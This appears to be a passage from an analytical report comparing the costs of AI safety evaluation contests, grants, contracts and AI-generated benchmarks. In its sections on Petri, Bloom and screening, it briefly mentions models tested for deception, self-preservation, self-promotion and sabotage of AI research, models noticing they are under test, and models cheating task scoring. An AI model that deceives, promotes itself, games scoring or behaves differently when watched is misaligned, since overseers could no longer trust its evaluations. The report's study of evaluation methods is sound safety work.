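| Prizes | $500,000 | $0 |
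| Organisers' and judges' time | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Computing | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Entrants' work | $0 | $2,400,000 |
| Total | $700,000 | $2,600,000 |

Prizes count as zero in the last column because they only move money from the sponsor to the winners. The largest real cost is the 24,000 hours that entrants spend, about as much as 12 people work in a year. Cutting the prizes to $50,000 would lower the sponsor's bill to $250,000, but the total would stay at $2.6 million if the same people still entered.

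The value of those hours is the most uncertain number in the table. Somebody who enters for fun gives up much less than $100 an hour. A sponsor who cares only about AI safety might count just the hours that entrants take from other safety work. If those hours are a tenth of the total, the loss is 2,400 hours, or $240,000. If most entrants are safety researchers who set aside their own projects, the loss is close to the full $2.4 million.

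Other people often cover part of the sponsor's share too. Volunteer judges save the sponsor money, but they give up time they could spend on other work. According to OpenAI, the cloud company Runpod sponsored $1 million of computing for Parameter Golf. That is up to $500 for each of the 2,000 entries. At that rate, 600 entries would use $300,000 of computing instead of $50,000.

### Prize money per winner

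| Contest | Prize money | Winners | Prize money per winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contest | $500,000 | 10 | $50,000 |
| SafeBench | $250,000 | 8 | $31,250 |
| Google DeepMind and Kaggle's 2026 contest | $200,000 | 14 | $14,300 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $55,000 | 11 | $5,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | $500,000 | 550 | $910 |

These figures understate what it costs to get an evaluation that people use, partly because many winners are never used. SafeBench's total payout works out to $62,500 for each winner that a developer or government is known to have used. Humanity's Last Exam paid an average of only $200 for each of its 2,500 public questions, not counting the reviewers' time or the later audit.

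Measuring how well people do on an evaluation can cost as much as a prize. METR's human baselines for HCAST took about eight hours per task. At that rate, an evaluation with 40 tasks would take about 320 hours, or $32,000 at $100 an hour, which is slightly more than the average SafeBench prize. A sponsor would also have to pay for repairs to the evaluation.

### Grants and commissioned experts

Research grants cover salaries, computing and testing, so they give a better idea of the full cost. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, awarded $25 million through its 2023 call for benchmarks of AI agents. It expected grants to range from $300,000 to $3 million and last six months to two years.

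Among these grants, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.7 million over two years for a test of how well models evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research. It also recommended $1,052,500 for tests of whether agents can speed up AI research, according to Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)*. A benchmark of hacking ability received $2,077,350, according to Longterm Wiki's *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. These three grants average $1.6 million, about 50 times the average SafeBench prize. But Cybench received both a grant and a SafeBench prize, so the prize does not reflect what it cost to build.

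A grant-maker can shape the work before it starts. The 2023 call asked for realistic tasks, at least some of which would take an expert several hours, and for scores likely to rise gradually as models improve. It excluded tests of models' values and of whether models refuse harmful requests, which left most alignment evaluations to other funders. Anyone could apply, including outsiders, but applicants had to persuade a grant-maker to fund them before they had built anything. The later call for capability evaluations offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant.

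Commissioning experts gives the sponsor more control. The European Commission's AI Office put out a €9.08 million tender in six lots, five of which cover specific risks such as hacking and loss of control, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The average lot is worth about €1.5 million. The work includes workshops to model each risk and new evaluation tools that the Commission keeps private, according to the tender text in AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*.

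The research organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio, a biosecurity group in the consortium, had already won a US government contract for similar tests (SecureBio, 2026). Such specialists can handle answer keys that are too dangerous to send to 600 strangers. But sponsors tend to hire people with a record in the field, who may think of the same tests as their peers.

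Checking expert-written tasks is expensive, even without counting the time spent writing them. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that reviewing the tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, cost at least $566,296, or about $430 a task. The estimate assumes 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations and five 109-minute reviews per task. The review time is a guess based on how long experts needed to grade models' answers.

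### Contract task builders and in-house teams

AI developers already buy training tasks in bulk, and these tasks have the same basic parts as an evaluation. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people who build or buy them. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. Simulating a website adds about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000.

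A sponsor of evaluations should usually buy exclusive rights, because a builder who keeps resale rights to a task may sell it to a developer for training. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If the usual prices are for non-exclusive tasks, 40 exclusive tasks could cost from $32,000 to $400,000.

Contractors still need supervision. One company founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Buyers worry that contractors will have language models write the tasks, and that models will find ways to cheat the scoring. Sponsors can also only contract for what they know how to specify, so contracts work well for getting more hacking challenges but poorly for discovering an overlooked danger.

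Developers are also building more tasks themselves, to avoid paying vendors' margins, keep their plans secret and use their own knowledge of AI research. Their staff can also test the tasks on unreleased models. Two engineers working for three months would cost about $100,000 at the rate used here. That is cheap if they know what to build, but they will produce a narrower range of ideas than 600 contest participants.

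### Evaluations written by AI

AI systems can now do much of this work. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that tests models for behaviour such as deception. A researcher describes a situation in a short text called a seed. One model, the auditor, then plays the user and simulates any tools, and another model scores the conversation. The announcement, *Petri*, describes testing a hypothesis in minutes, without having to build an environment or read the transcripts by hand.

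Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Few winning contest entries have been used as regularly. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026. Petri's third version can run tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software, which makes it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

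Petri tests models for a wide range of problems, while Bloom, another Anthropic tool, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) used it to produce four evaluations in a few days, including tests of self-preservation and of a model's bias towards itself. They list DarkBench's 110 prompts on brand bias among earlier hand-built work on similar topics.

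Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from models instructed to show odd behaviours. It did so for nine of the ten behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. They also scored 40 transcripts by hand, and the best model judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86. These results show that the judge can recognise a behaviour in a transcript, but not that behaviour in the simulated situations predicts behaviour in real use. Bloom is also unsuitable for checking whether code works or a proof is correct, so it can't replace most dangerous-capability evaluations.

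Other systems write tasks with exact answers very cheaply. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports producing 1,854 tasks from five textbooks over ten days for about $515 in model fees, or 28 cents a task. METR, by comparison, paid $3,000 for a ten-hour task. The two kinds of task are very different, but a sponsor who mainly needs more questions on a known subject no longer needs a crowd to write them.

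### Screening becomes the bottleneck

Most of the money spent on machine generation goes to rejected work. For *EnactToM* (2026), a test of whether agents can keep track of what others know, generating a task cost $0.74, but each accepted task cost $9.70 because the system made about 13 attempts for every one it kept. Human review is far more expensive. Generating a thousand candidates at $0.74 each costs $740, while paying a specialist to review each one for half an hour would cost $50,000.

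Automatic checks can reduce that cost, but they miss some important faults. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta in which an AI agent builds coding benchmarks from the company's past software changes. The agent runs several models on each draft and revises it until stronger models beat weaker ones and the scores are neither too high nor too low. A round of about 480 runs can finish within a few hours, but people still had to intervene on three of the five benchmarks.

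Engineers then reviewed 30 of the finished tasks and rated 15 good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. Because the sample is small, the true share of poor tasks could be anywhere from about 8% to 39%. Most of the poor tasks had unclear or incomplete instructions. The automatic checks can't detect this problem if it lowers every model's score equally.

A benchmark can also rank models correctly without measuring their work properly. Shahidi and colleagues tried a scoring model that read only the agent's own account of its work, not the code. It still ranked the models in the expected order, and the system rejected it only because nearly all its scores were too high.

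Requiring models to score in the expected order would be a mistake in many safety contests. Every winning task in the Inverse Scaling Prize would have failed this check, because larger models did worse on it. For a new test of deception, nobody knows in advance which model should score better. Automatic checks therefore work best for familiar abilities, which is where new evaluations are least needed.

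Agents can make tasks harder automatically, but revising a task until models fail it can favour wrong answer keys, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam. In *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote scientific tasks and revised them when other agents solved them too easily. Average accuracy was 22.4 percentage points lower than on a human-made benchmark in computational biology and 25.5 points lower in materials science, and model judges rated the new tasks' quality higher. The system also checks that each task has a clear answer, but the model that checks a task may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it.

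Collecting more entries is a poor substitute for judging them well. To get a winner as good as the one that three judges per entry would pick from 600 entries, a sponsor with one judge per entry would need about 75,000 entries. Reading them would take 37,500 hours instead of 900.

People also still supply many of the starting ideas. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 types of risk. A model expanded each set into 100 candidates, and the system kept 60 of them. The final 1,072 scenarios are therefore based on 112 written by experts. If the experts overlooked a type of risk, generating more scenarios would not have revealed it.

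Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that most of the work on new seeds is brainstorming possible behaviours and situations. Anthropic asks the public to contribute more seeds, and the library had 181 by January 2026. Variations on a known test are cheap to generate, so a sponsor doesn't need a crowd for them, but a crowd can still suggest what to test. A contest could ask for seeds instead of finished benchmarks. At two hours each, 600 seeds would take 1,200 hours instead of 24,000, and a sponsor could run each one on several models.

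Somebody would still have to read the transcripts. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, Claude models mentioned being tested about half as often. But some models also took less unprompted action, and staff who read the transcripts found that the chances to misbehave had probably become so subtle that the models missed them. A sponsor who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the models had become safer. *automated alignment is harder than you think* warns more generally that automating safety research, including designing evaluations, could produce badly misleading assessments even if the AI agents involved are not trying to deceive anyone.

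### Talent, training and attention

Organisers often justify contests by benefits other than the entries. Of these benefits, finding talent has the best evidence. METR, for example, hired someone from an Apart sprint. OpenAI lists finding talent as one of the goals of Parameter Golf and calls the results useful, but does not report how many people it hired.

A contest shows what people without famous employers can do, but a work test does this more cheaply. If a sponsor pays 100 applicants $100 an hour for four hours each, the test costs $40,000 and takes 400 hours of applicants' time, compared with 24,000 hours for the contest in the example. A work test reaches fewer people, because only those who already want the job will apply. A weekend sprint is a reasonable compromise for an organisation that wants to find people who have never considered safety work.

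Fellowships can produce both researchers and evaluations. Petri came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. If a fellow costs $50,000 in stipend, mentoring and computing, the example's $700,000 would pay for 14 fellows. But Petri is one success picked with hindsight, and fellowships need applicants good enough to benefit from months of mentoring. Apart uses its contest sprints to find such applicants for its fellowship.

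The case for contests as training is weaker, because the evidence shows who took part but not what they learned. Most of the promising teams in Georgia Tech's safety track were new to the field, and OpenAI found that coding agents and free computing helped more people take part in Parameter Golf. Entrants who submit a flawed test and hear only that they lost may learn very little, whereas a course can give everyone feedback. An organiser with more applicants than places could compare the two by randomly offering half the applicants a sprint and the other half a short course of the same length, then asking both groups to find the faults in a new evaluation.

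Contests can also draw attention to a neglected question. The Inverse Scaling Prize led Anthropic, DeepMind and Google to test tasks submitted by outsiders. A good paper or workshop might have achieved this for less money, but it would not have had dozens of teams searching for examples. That advantage is smaller for topics that already attract many researchers, such as jailbreaks.

### When a contest is worth its cost

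| Source | Cost | Speed | New ideas | Sponsor's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open contest | $5,000 to $50,000 in prizes per winning evaluation, plus other costs | A weekend to a year, then development | Many, if judges recognise them | Low |
| Research grant | $200,000 to $5 million | Six months to two years | Depends on who applies | Moderate |
| Commissioned experts | About €1.5 million per lot in the EU tender | Slow to start | Mostly from known specialists | High |
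| Contract task builders | $200 to $2,000 a task, more if exclusive | Fast once the sponsor has a specification | Few | High if exclusive |
| In-house team | About $100,000 for 1,000 hours | Weeks to months | Limited to what staff think of | Highest |
| AI systems | $0.28 to $10 a task, plus review | Hours to days | Mostly variations on human ideas | High, but needs checking |

A sponsor can work out how many used evaluations a contest must yield to be cheaper than another source. Let C be the cost of the contest, D the cost of finishing each winner, and A what a finished evaluation would cost elsewhere. The contest breaks even when the number of evaluations that somebody uses is

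C / (A − D).

Suppose the engineering and human baselines needed to finish a winner cost about $50,000, including a month of engineering. If an average grant of $1.6 million leads to a used evaluation four times in five, A is $2 million. For an expensive contract, A might be $450,000, with $400,000 for exclusive tasks and $50,000 for finishing work.

| Alternative | Used evaluations needed, counting the sponsor's costs | Used evaluations needed, counting everyone's costs |
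|---|---|---|
| Grant | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Expensive contract | 1.8 | 6.5 |

If half of the contest's ten winners came into use, as at SafeBench, the contest would beat grants on both measures. It would beat the contract only if the entrants' time were counted as free. If four of those five evaluations would have existed anyway, the contest should get credit for only one. It would then be cheaper than a grant for the sponsor, but more expensive for everyone combined, and worse than the contract on both measures. The comparison also favors the contest by treating all evaluations as equally valuable, when an entry built in 40 hours will rarely match a benchmark that a team spent two years on.

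The most effective way to cut costs is to ask for less work from entrants who will lose. Suppose 600 entrants each spend four hours on a design, and the sponsor pays the ten best teams for 200 hours of building each. The total is 4,400 hours instead of 24,000. With the same judging and computing costs, the combined cost to the sponsor and entrants falls from $2.6 million to $640,000, and the contest needs only 1.6 used evaluations to match the expensive contract's cost per used evaluation. Part of the saving could pay for extra reviews, since designs are harder to judge than finished tests.

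On this account, a contest is the better choice when the sponsor doesn't know what to test, an entry takes hours rather than weeks to make, and running entries on models quickly exposes most of the bad ones. The case for a contest is stronger if entrants would not otherwise be doing safety work and an engineer is ready to finish the winning entries. A grant is better when the work needs a team for many months, such as building a large set of realistic tasks with human baselines. A contract is better when the sponsor can already write the specification or has to keep the test secret.
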